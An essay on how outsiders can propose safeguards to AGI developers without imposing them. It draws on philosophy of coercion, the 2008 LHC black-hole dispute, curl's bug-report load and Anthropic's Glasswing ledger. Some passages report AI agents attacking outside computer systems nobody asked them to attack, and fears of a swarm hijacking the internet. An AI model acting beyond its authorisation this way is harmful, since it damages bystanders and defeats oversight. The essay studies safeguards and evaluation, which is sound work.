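# How outsiders can propose safeguards to an AGI development team without imposing them

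## Developers, outsiders and the safeguards at issue

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and many people outside those companies have views on the precautions they should take. These outsiders include academics, campaigners, professional testers of AI models, and people who work for governments. Most of them can propose precautions but cannot make a company adopt them.

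AGI is loosely defined, as people who use the term know. The expert survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) acknowledged that its own definition was vague. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is more exact, and plans for a system that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree on whether it is AGI. This matters little for deciding who should take which precautions, because the precautions in dispute mostly concern models that companies already run or are now training.

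### Who is building it, and who decides

A developer is the company, laboratory or project team that builds the system and decides how to build and release it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a company as a developer if it trains a model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do, but not if it only puts somebody else's model into its own product.

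In 2023 the survey named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that said they aimed to build AGI, and included Microsoft and Meta because their research was similar. The core of that list still holds in late 2026. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of safety promises, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amazon is also close to this group, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists it among the companies it has piloted risk assessments with. No Chinese developer signed the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), treats coordination with authoritarian countries as a separate and harder step, which he leaves to governments.

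The chief executive and senior managers of such a company decide what to train, how much to spend on precautions and when to release. A board of directors oversees them and can usually replace the chief executive. An internal safety group tests the models, writes up the risks and recommends precautions. The group's power to delay a release varies by company.

An outsider would naturally take a proposal to the safety group, but that group may be the least able to adopt it. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Brundage and colleagues describe a more routine version of the problem, in which safety teams are pressured to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a release date. If a company's own safety specialists can be overruled, convincing them may not be enough to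 get a safeguard adopted. The signatories of the White House accord promised independent board oversight and outside evaluators as well as internal controls, which might help. However, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary, and Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

### What an outsider can see

An outsider is anyone with no authority inside the developer. Outsiders are in very different positions, and it is most useful to sort them by what they can see and what they can do about it.

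Commentators work from public information. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with a published essay by Amodei that commercial incentives make AI's risks worse, then asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Making that argument doesn't require confidential documents. But a commentator with only public information cannot tell whether a particular model is safe to release, or whether the company has already tried the precaution they plan to recommend.

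A researcher with an ordinary user account can do more, such as looking for requests that a model should refuse but doesn't, or measuring how often it gets medical questions wrong. Most outside assessment relies on this kind of access or on published information. Brundage and colleagues think such assessment is valuable but insufficient, because a developer may use its most dangerous systems only internally, or give selected customers a version with fewer restrictions, and a researcher who tests the public product will see neither. They add that a company's published account of its own tests usually gives too little detail to show under what conditions the company ran them, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

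Reviewers under contract see confidential material on agreed terms. This kind of access became much deeper at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access like that of an employee. Such people are called embedded evaluators, and according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk directly to staff. The depth of access varies between contracts. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

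A reviewer's findings do not automatically reach anyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The reviewers could freely publish their top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers of the published version therefore have a better-informed opinion to rely on but, like other commentators, cannot see much of the evidence behind it.

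Finally, there are public bodies with the legal power to demand information or forbid a release. Amodei points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own employees. The closest familiar examples in AI are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that these two bodies tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. These results came from testing, which a body can do without the power to order a repair.

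Outsiders who know more about a company do not always have more power over it. An embedded evaluator may know nearly as much as an employee but have no say in decisions, while a legislature can bind a company whose models it barely understands. Some organisations also have more than one role. METR reviews companies under agreements with them and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

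### Which safeguards a developer can add late

A safeguard is any technical or organisational precaution in building, securing, testing or releasing a system. Respondents to the 2023 survey considered fifty safeguards and then suggested fifty more. Most of these fall under security against theft, testing before release, limits on use, internal procedures, or decisions to delay or stop. They make very different demands on a developer, and an outsider who does not know what a proposal demands will find it hard to understand the developer's answer.

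Limits on use are usually the easiest safeguards to add at a late stage. If tests show that a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, the developer can restrict it to vetted customers. Shah and colleagues treat such a restriction as a measure applied to the system around the model, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. The restriction takes modest engineering work, though the lost sales may be a serious cost. Removing the dangerous ability from the model would be more thorough, but Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this had "so far remained elusive technically".

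Some tests can also be added late in development. To check for a dangerous ability, a developer gives the model tasks that stand in for it, having decided beforehand what score will require further precautions. Google DeepMind does this under its Frontier Safety Framework. (A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what precautions follow.) One more test of a finished model takes computing time and staff hours, and might cause a delay of days. But some problems appear long before the model is finished. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, after another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught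 this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. To allow testing during training, a developer has to open its working process to the testers, which is a much larger request than adding a test of the finished model.

A good example of an internal procedure is the rule that the people who attack a model's defences should not be the people who built them. Shah and colleagues recommend this separation because a single team is likely to share the same blind spots. A company can introduce it mid-project by moving staff or hiring outside partners, without changing the model. The rule does change who can tell whom that the work is not good enough, and managers may find that harder than the engineering.

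Security against theft affects more of the project, because it changes the daily routine of nearly everyone who builds the model. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. One obvious precaution is to let fewer people access the weights on their own. But researchers work with the weights every day. Shah and colleagues explain that the developer must first build interfaces through which staff can do their ordinary work, and then harden those interfaces against intruders. This work is also poorly suited to the last month before release, because securing the weights then does nothing about a copy that somebody has already taken.

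A decision to delay or stop needs no engineering, and a chief executive could make it the evening before a launch. It still puts more at risk than any other safeguard, because it threatens the budget, the launch and the company's lead over its rivals together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. He does not think one company can slow the whole field, so his plan for that relies on coordination between companies. He warns that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support. An outsider who asks a single developer to wait may therefore be asking for something the developer thinks will work only if its competitors wait too.

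Developers have a stated reason to prefer safeguards they can add quickly. Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they concentrated on precautions that fit easily into existing training methods and that a company could put in place at short notice. They accepted that other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubted that these would be ready in time. They also thought AI might speed up AI research itself, leaving very little time to notice a problem and react. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that this acceleration had begun across the industry. A proposal that requires a developer to rebuild its training methods therefore starts at a disadvantage, even if it is the better idea.

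The 2023 survey offers weak evidence of the same preference. Its organisers approached 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Some 98% agreed that AGI companies should test for dangerous abilities and commission outside audits of their models. Disagreement was highest, at 16%, over whether companies should avoid sudden jumps in capability, and support was weakest for notifying other laboratories. Those two proposals bear directly on pace and competition. However, even the least popular proposals had more supporters than opponents, and company respondents were, if anything, keener on the list as a whole than academics were. Abstract wording may also have raised agreement, as the organisers suspected, because it is easier to favour testing in general than a particular test that delays a release.

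### The gap between bearing the risk and controlling it

People outside the companies bear part of the risk. The agents in the Hugging Face incident belonged to OpenAI, a separate company from Hugging Face. Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal, but fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Customers, bystanders and countries would bear those losses, and Brundage and colleagues observe that such people have little ability to scrutinise or contest the decisions that expose them to the risk.

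Outsiders also know less than the developer does. Some of this gap is deliberate and defensible. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. But the developer may not know enough either. METR reported that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Brundage and colleagues add that a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, which is one reason a less informed outsider may sometimes notice what the experts have missed.

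Developers also have commercial reasons to hurry. The day after the companies signed the White House accord, Basu reported that Anthropic, in a leaked share prospectus, had laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. But commercial interests do not always favor speed. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its own share offering until it could make confident safety decisions, and Amodei maintains that a reputation for responsible practice attracts recruits and pushes rivals to copy it. Yet Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom, in which his own company competes, "very real".

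Developers have reasons to put off adding a safeguard, and many of the people who would benefit from it can't add it themselves or easily tell whether it would work. This raises three questions. May outsiders propose safeguards to a developer, given that their proposals take up its time and may rest on poor information? How can they propose them while leaving the decision with the developer? And what may they do if the developer refuses?

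## What separates a suggestion from an imposition

One outsider might write to the developer's safety group to explain why a model needs another test before release, while another might ask a court to forbid the release until the company has run that test. Both want the same safeguard, so the difference between suggesting and imposing must lie in how the outsider asks and what happens if the developer refuses. Philosophers worked out most of the relevant ideas while writing about other questions, such as how a ruler should take advice and whether someone who gives in to a robber acts freely.

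### Counsel, commands and threats

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, his 1651 treatise on government, complained that people confuse advice with orders because both are phrased as "do this". For Hobbes, someone giving a command expects the hearer to act simply because the speaker wills it, while someone giving counsel argues that the action would benefit the hearer. He concluded that counsel cannot oblige anyone, because a person who ignores good advice hurts only himself. The one exception he allowed was that a promise to follow advice turns it into a command. An AI developer could easily make such a promise by signing a contract to act on an auditor's findings. It would then have given up some of its freedom to refuse, however politely the auditor words them.

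The rest of Hobbes's argument fits AGI less well. When a developer refuses a safeguard, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company, so the outsider who proposed it may be partly protecting himself. By Hobbes's definition, that isn't counsel. It seems better to keep his point about reasons and drop his point about who benefits. A man who asks the factory next door to mend a leaking tank does so for his own sake, but the owner can still consider whether the tank leaks. Without the point about who benefits, the owner's freedom to refuse needs a different basis, most obviously that he never agreed to take orders from his neighbour.

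Hobbes described something between advice and orders, which he called exhortation, or "counsel vehemently pressed". The exhorter appeals to the listener's passions, and is most effective with a crowd, because a single listener can interrupt and examine the argument. Hobbes took the vehemence as a sign that the speaker wanted something for himself. That is unfair to someone who sincerely believes others are in danger, but he was right that a mostly emotional speech gives the listener little to check.

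The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argues in *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (1997), a Spanish translation of a 1982 essay, that a person who gives an order intends the order itself to be a reason to act, whatever its content, and intends it to end the hearer's own deliberation. A sergeant who shouts "halt" expects the recruit to stop without considering whether halting is wise. Owens similarly writes in *What is the problem with authority* that a person obeys when they are moved by the source of the command rather than by the merits of complying.

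A rough test for telling a suggestion from an imposition is to remove the proposer's name and see what is left. A memo that describes a flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a likely repair is nearly as useful unsigned, while a statement that a famous scientist considers the model unsafe depends entirely on the name. An expert's opinion is still evidence, and a developer can sensibly give it weight, but the developer can also weigh it against other evidence, which an order does not allow.

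A robber has no authority, so threats need separate treatment. The usual starting point is Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which builds on an account by Hart and Tony Honoré. In that account, the coercer threatens to bring about some consequence if the victim does a certain thing, which makes doing it much less attractive. The coercer makes the threat to deter the victim and intends the victim to recognise it as a threat, and the victim gives way. The threat can be a bluff, as long as the victim believes it.

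Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, which was roughly what would have happened in the normal course of events. A proposal is a threat if it makes refusal worse than that baseline. He then considered a slave whose owner beats him every day and now proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick's answer was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

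Critics objected to making the answer depend on the recipient's preference. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) explains a different objection, from Harry Frankfurt, using the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred to compare the proposal with how things would stand without the proposer's contribution. Philosophers haven't settled on one baseline, and some disputes about outside pressure on developers are disputes about which one to use.

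### Three tests and a scale

Hobbes's idea of the freedom to refuse suggests asking who has the final say on whether the developer adopts the safeguard. Nozick's work on threats suggests asking whether the proposer has arranged a penalty for refusal. Hart's account of commands suggests asking whether the case for the safeguard rests on reasons the developer can weigh or on the proposer's standing.

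It makes sense to apply the decision test first. If the developer will end up with the safeguard whether or not it agrees, the proposer is imposing it. If the developer can refuse, but the proposer has arranged for refusal to harm it, the proposer is applying pressure. A suggestion leaves the decision with the developer, adds no penalty for refusing and gives reasons. Some proposals fit none of these descriptions. For example, an open letter with many distinguished signatures and no argument may carry no penalty for refusal, but it gives the developer nothing to consider except who signed it. Such a letter is a demand, though usually a harmless one because the developer can ignore it.

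Extreme pressure is hard to tell from imposition. A company that would lose its largest customer by refusing still makes a choice, but so does a man who hands his wallet to a robber. Scott Anderson (2011) contrasts "pressure" accounts of coercion, which focus on how a threat affects the victim's choices, with an enforcement approach, which focuses on the coercer's power to enforce demands. He prefers the enforcement approach and thinks it explains why states insist on a monopoly over the right to coerce. By that standard, a legal requirement backed by fines is an imposition, even if a rich company could pay them, because the state can escalate until the company complies. A boycott, even a ruinous one, is pressure. The line isn't perfectly clean, since a cloud provider that can cut off a developer's computing power may be able to stop a training run faster than a court could.

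This scale measures how much of the decision the outsider leaves to the developer, not whether the action is right. A suggestion can be bad advice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that although people usually regard coercion as wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, few think it is never justified, since no society seems able to function without some authorised use of it. Whether a refused safeguard may ever be imposed is a separate question.

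### Hard cases

| What the outsider does | Who decides | Cost arranged for refusal | What the case rests on | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a private letter | Developer | None | Reasons | Suggestion |
| Publishes a scorecard | Developer | A low public grade | Stated criteria | Mild pressure |
| Reports a flaw with a publication deadline | Developer | Publication before a repair | Evidence of the flaw | Pressure, or an offer of time |
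| Sets a condition as a customer or investor | Developer | A lost sale or lost funding | Bargaining power, perhaps with reasons | A term of trade, or pressure |
| Gives advice as a body that could regulate | Developer, for now | None stated | Reasons and standing | Suggestion, or pressure if refusal invites regulation |
| Goes on hunger strike outside the office | Developer | Publicity and guilt | The striker's resolve | Pressure |
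| Brings a lawsuit | Court | Legal expense, then perhaps an order | Legal argument, made to a judge | Pressure, then imposition if the suit succeeds |
| Commits sabotage | Saboteur | None | Force | Unilateral imposition |

A scorecard that grades companies on their safety practices is a form of pressure, though a fairly innocent one. Like a suggestion, it offers reasons, in the form of criteria the company can read and dispute. But the publisher also attaches public embarrassment to ignoring those criteria, usually hoping that the embarrassment will change something. If the grades are accurate, a badly graded company loses only a reputation it had not earned, and it is hard to see what right it had to that reputation. A publisher who lowered a grade because the company had refused an unrelated request would be making a threat on any baseline.

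Whether a deadline for publishing a flaw is a threat depends on what the researcher would otherwise have done. A researcher finds a way round a model's defences, tells the developer privately and says she will publish in ninety days. The deadline is a threat if she would otherwise have kept quiet, but it gives the developer three extra months if she would otherwise have published that afternoon. A developer can honestly describe it either way, and its choice probably depends on whether it thinks researchers ought to publish such things at all. Her motive matters too, because under Hart and Honoré's conditions a threat has to aim at changing what the other person does. Someone who publishes only so that users can protect themselves isn't threatening the developer, even if the developer hurries to repair the flaw. Most researchers probably want both to protect users and to get the flaw repaired.

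Frankfurt's merchant example also helps with customers. A hospital that will buy a developer's model only after an outside security test is setting a term of trade, because the developer had no claim to the hospital's money. But if the hospital has used the model for years and now says it will leave unless the test is done, the developer has come to rely on the income. By Nozick's normal course of events, this would be a threat, while by Frankfurt's subtraction it might be a poorer offer, like the merchant's higher price. On the scale, it seems right to call it pressure, since the hospital has arranged for the developer to lose income it expected to keep if it refuses. An investor's condition works in much the same way until the investor controls enough votes to replace the chief executive. At that point the investor has authority inside the company and is no longer an outsider.

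Hobbes observed that people entitled to command often soften their orders by putting them in "the tune and phrase of counsel". A developer that receives a friendly recommendation from a public body may reasonably wonder whether it is advice or an order. That depends on whether the body would treat a refusal as grounds for using its powers, or for asking the legislature to give it some, rather than on how the recommendation is worded. An official who wants the recommendation to be taken as advice can say in writing that refusal will have no such consequence, provided that this is true.

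In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London, calling for an end to the race to build more powerful AI. The decision test understates the pressure this put on the companies. They remained free to refuse, and the strikers bore nearly all the physical harm. But the strikers deliberately made each further day of refusal bring more publicity and more worry about their health, and agreement would have ended both. The strike also added no argument for the safeguard. It showed that the protesters were sincere, which might persuade an executive to reread the arguments, but sincere people can be wrong. A hunger strike of this kind is close to what Hobbes meant by exhortation.

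A lawsuit moves closer to an imposition as it proceeds. When the claimant files it, the developer still decides whether to adopt the safeguard, though it now has to pay lawyers and perhaps hand over documents. If the claimant wins an order, the court decides. The order is an imposition, but not a unilateral one, because the claimant had to convince the court through an accepted procedure.

Sabotage shows why the question of who decides has to come before the question of whether refusal is penalized. Someone who secretly disables a training run attaches no penalty to refusal, because he never gives the developer a chance to refuse. Judged on penalties alone, he would seem as mild as someone who writes a letter. Even if he has excellent reasons and explained them to the company beforehand, his act is not a suggestion, because he made the decision himself.

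### The Large Hadron Collider in 2008

In the same few months of 2008, some outsiders suggested precautions to the Large Hadron Collider project while others sued to restrain it, over the same alleged danger. The collider is a particle accelerator in a ring about 27 kilometres round, under the border between France and Switzerland. It belongs to CERN, an intergovernmental laboratory that then had twenty member states. The machine was designed to collide protons at 14 teraelectronvolts (TeV), about seven times the energy of its nearest rival.

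According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), two teams of theorists showed in 2001 that the collider could produce microscopic black holes under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that these would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Nobody had observed Hawking radiation, so critics asked what would happen if the theory was wrong. In June 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a much fuller answer. Cosmic rays strike dense stars with enormous energy, so if collisions could make dangerous black holes, certain white dwarfs and neutron stars would not have survived to their present age. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a study of how to assess very unlikely disasters, praised this work as a good example of limiting a risk with several separate arguments.

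On 10 August 2008, Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist working as a German civil servant, posted *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* in a private capacity. He was not convinced by Giddings and Mangano's paper, though in a later revision of his own he calls it "excellent" and uses many of its equations. He borrowed a published model in which Hawking radiation starts out very weak. A black hole could then survive long enough to swallow about a kilogram of matter, after which it would radiate energy equivalent to 12 megatons of TNT every second. Such an object would hardly affect a white dwarf, so the survival of white dwarfs could not rule it out. Plaga also objected that Giddings and Mangano had left out the lightest black holes, for which the equations are unreliable. He thought these might pass straight through a white dwarf without stopping.

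He then proposed three measures "for further discussion", at least for the start-up phase. CERN should raise the collision energy by small factors, such as two, checking for signs of danger before each increase. It should not run the machine while analysing only a tiny fraction of the collisions (the plan was to record about one in ten million). And it should set up its detectors and operating procedures to detect a long-lived black hole immediately, so that staff could stop and study the event. He noted that raising the energy in steps would be pointless without this last measure, and that all three would reduce the risk but not remove it.

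This is a suggestion by all three tests. Plaga left the decision to CERN, arranged no penalty and gave reasons that any specialist could check. Hobbes thought that people whom the ruler had not asked for counsel could not give good advice on foreign affairs, because they had not seen the letters and treaties. Plaga was also an outsider, but he was an exception because the project's safety argument was public, including the equations.

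Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied to Plaga within 19 days, shortly before the planned start. In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, they argued that he had used a relation between mass and radius where it did not apply. They said the corrected power output would be about a tenth of a microwatt, smaller than his figure by a factor of 10<sup>23</sup>. They complained that he had misquoted them and used the literature selectively, and concluded that their earlier results stood. They did not address his point about the lightest black holes or mention his three measures.

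That last omission is defensible only if the answer to the physics was complete, because then there was no danger for the measures to reduce. In *The Black Hole Case*, a law professor's history of the controversy, Johnson (2009) found the reply "decidedly icy" and the misquotation trivial, since Plaga had dropped a single "or". Plaga corrected it in a revised version, accepted a source his critics had recommended, and insisted that they had criticised him for using a formula he had not used. Johnson found no further response from them, and guessed that they did not want to lend an outsider credibility by replying again.

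In 2009 Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, who had devised the model Plaga borrowed, published a paper with Sergio Fabi arguing against catastrophic growth. Plaga replied that he agreed with their calculations but disputed an assumption that kept a crucial mass in the theory below 10,000 kilograms. So the suggestion did start a discussion of its merits, though mostly with other specialists rather than the people running the machine.

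In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii, rather than CERN, to stop the collider until the US government had complied with its environmental review law. They sued CERN and several American bodies. In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN, so the collider was not a "major Federal action" under that law. The judge accepted that the debate concerned more people than physicists, but held that it belonged in the political process. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that Wagner's speculative fear did not give him standing to sue. It added that the plaintiffs had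 never properly served CERN, so even a victory would not have affected the collider.

European courts didn't help the critics either. Johnson reports that a Swiss court dismissed one lawsuit because a treaty gives CERN immunity. In August 2008, the European Court of Human Rights refused to block the collider's start, although Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* noted that a complaint about the right to life was still open.

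The German case is the best comparison with Plaga's proposal because both concerned collision energy. A German citizen living in Zurich wanted a court to make her government use its membership of CERN to hold the collider to energies that older machines had already reached. The limit would have stayed until somebody disproved the danger, whereas Plaga's plan would have let CERN continue to full power if it saw nothing that it judged alarming. Even if the citizen had won, the ruling might not have imposed anything on CERN, because Germany was one of twenty members and most decisions there needed only a simple majority. The court would have compelled Germany, which could then have argued, voted and applied pressure.

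She lost in the lower courts, and in February 2010 Germany's constitutional court declined to take up her complaint (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). The judges held that the worse a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be before the state must act, and that current scientific knowledge must practically rule out an apocalyptic one. But they also held that a complainant must first show coherently that a danger exists. The state doesn't have to disprove isolated warnings by experiment, because officials would then be unable to tell relevant warnings from hypothetical prophecies. The higher administrative court in Münster rejected her claim again in 2012, finding no evidence against CERN's safety reports, according to the news report *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012). Even in court, she still needed reasons that a sceptical listener could weigh.

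There is no sign that anybody took Plaga's advice, although an outsider who looked only at the sequence of energies might think so. CERN started at a lower energy than it had planned because of an electrical fault in 2008, which released a large amount of helium and tore part of the machine from its anchors. After more than a year of repairs, CERN chose to run at 7 TeV, half the design energy. Plaga himself attributed the reduction to technical problems. The reduced energy was still about 3.5 times what earlier machines had reached, well above the factor of two he had suggested, and CERN raised it to 8 TeV in April 2012.

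Neither approach got a safeguard adopted, but Plaga received a technical answer in less than three weeks, while the American plaintiffs never got a ruling on whether the machine was safe. Plaga's courtesy may explain the difference, but so may his competence, since he was an astrophysicist who engaged with the latest safety paper on its own terms. One case is not enough to separate the two effects.

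### Advisers who can speak in public

A developer might find this distinction between suggesting and imposing too neat. Any outsider with an audience can embarrass the company, and both sides know it. On this view, even the friendliest private letter from such an outsider contains a threat, so it can't be just a suggestion.

This confuses being able to do something with making it depend on the answer. By Hart and Honoré's conditions, a person who threatens has to tie a consequence to the other's choice in order to influence it. Plaga had already published when CERN's physicists replied, and nothing in his paper made his next step depend on whether CERN adopted his measures. The publicity was certainly unwelcome. Johnson describes a talk in August 2008 in which John Ellis, a CERN physicist, took colleagues through hostile press coverage, the lawsuits and a poll in which most people thought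 the collider not worth the risk. Plaga's paper may have made that worse. But CERN faced whatever harm the paper did as soon as he posted it, and he had not arranged any further harm if CERN refused.

If the ability to publish counted as pressure, the category would be too broad to be useful. It would include both a researcher's polite email and a hunger strike, and a developer could dismiss both for the same reason. Developers can also publish, usually to bigger audiences, and we don't usually think a company is threatening its critics when it answers a letter.

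A suggestion is more like an imposition when the outsider hasn't said what will happen next. If a well-known commentator writes privately to recommend a safeguard, the company may suspect that she will publish an article if it refuses, and it may be right. She can address this by saying at the outset what she will publish and when, and that the company's reply won't change it. The company may still dislike the article, but it can't prevent it by agreeing, so it has less reason to accept a safeguard it thinks is a mistake. She could also remove the worry completely by promising to publish nothing, but that promise may be wrong to make if she has found something that endangers other people.

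A written warning can also hurt a developer later without anyone having planned it. If the company refuses a safeguard, the accident it was meant to prevent happens, and a journalist or a court finds the letter, the company will look worse than if nobody had warned it. That harm comes from the accident and the decision to run the risk, so it does not turn the original letter into pressure. But an outsider who ends the letter by reminding the company how it will look in court is applying pressure, because he is using the possible accident to make the company afraid to refuse instead of relying only on his case for the safeguard.

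## Whether outside advice disrupts the work

A developer that is free to refuse a suggestion still has to read it first. It might therefore object to outside advice even when the advice comes with no pressure at all. The objection would run roughly like this:

1. Few people inside the company can judge a safeguard, and they are already busy.
2. Outsiders don't know how the system works or what the company has already tried, so most of their proposals are unusable or redundant.
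3. Somebody has to read the bad proposals to find the good ones, which delays the project.
4. Delay helps rivals who take fewer precautions.
5. A company that explains its refusals may give away secrets.

The argument's conclusion is that outsiders who care about safety should keep quiet. It applies equally to a sincere engineer with a sensible idea, so it is harder to dismiss than a complaint about outsiders' motives.

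The best evidence on how much outside advice disrupts a team's work comes from software security, where outsiders have sent safety reports to busy teams for years and some teams have counted them.

### The curl project

curl is a free program and code library for moving data across the internet. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, and its developers put the number of installations at around thirty billion. Anybody may report a suspected security flaw to its security team, which had seven members in 2025 and rejects most of what it receives.

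Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, July 2025) that each security report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. Roughly 5% of that year's reports had described a real vulnerability. If a report takes four person-hours, which is a guess within Stenberg's range, the team was spending about 80 person-hours on reports for every real vulnerability. The extremes of the range give 30 and 240. In earlier years, when more than 15% of reports were real, the same guess gives less than 27 person-hours.

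Stenberg classed about a fifth of the 2025 reports as "AI slop", meaning text generated with an AI model and sent without checking. He suspected AI in many of the others. According to the Linux news site LWN, the team added a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Since April 2019 the project had also run a bug bounty, which had paid more than $100,000 in rewards for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg was proud of it, but he ended it on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for invented reports. He decided against charging people to submit reports, partly because a fee would put off some who had found real flaws.

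Reports dropped off in February, then returned in greater numbers and with much higher quality. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by April the team was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, slop was no longer a problem, and the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%. AI tools had improved over the same months, so it is hard to say how much ending the bounty contributed to the change. In May the team was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg spent almost all his working time on them.

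Better proposals may not solve the problem. The workload kept growing even after the outsiders improved, because a real flaw takes more work than an imaginary one. Somebody has to fix it, find out which versions contain it and explain it to users.

The team then ran something close to an experiment: it accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, and delayed its next release by two weeks to leave time for the backlog (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that, besides taking holidays, the maintainers reviewed queued contributions, returned to neglected parts of the code and filled gaps in the documentation. This is direct evidence that outside reports displace other work. Stenberg didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited from the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had.

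Six weeks after the pause ended, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. In rare conditions, it allowed a malicious server to run code on a user's machine. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks, and shipped the fix with twenty-one others on 14 October. If Tong had found the flaw at the start of July, her report would have waited a month, unless it came through a customer with a paid support contract.

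### Anthropic's ledger of flaws

Anthropic, Tong's employer, usually appears in this debate as a developer that receives advice, but it is an outsider to curl, a free software project. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic reports some of these flaws to the people who maintain the free software and lists them in a public ledger.

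The ledger's results look poor at first. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Of the 7,349 entries on 2 November, 217 were marked "fixed", 4,866 were with maintainers, 193 had not yet been sent, 1,654 duplicated other entries, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Garrity concluded that the project was overwhelming maintainers with "underwhelming findings".

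That conclusion is partly unfair. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the count with Anthropic's own dashboard and found that maintainers had patched 629 flaws, including the 217. He also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Not all of the 4,866 are real flaws awaiting repair, although Poireault describes them as validated. Anthropic (2026) says it sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers and that these may include false positives. Some projects had asked for unchecked findings.

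Even with the higher figure, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. In May they had patched 97 of 1,596, according to dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The proportion had doubled in five months, but the number of unpatched flaws had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The comparison is rough because Anthropic has since stopped counting many duplicates, as *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. A missing patch also doesn't necessarily mean that a maintainer ignored the report, since some will have rejected it and others may still be working on it.

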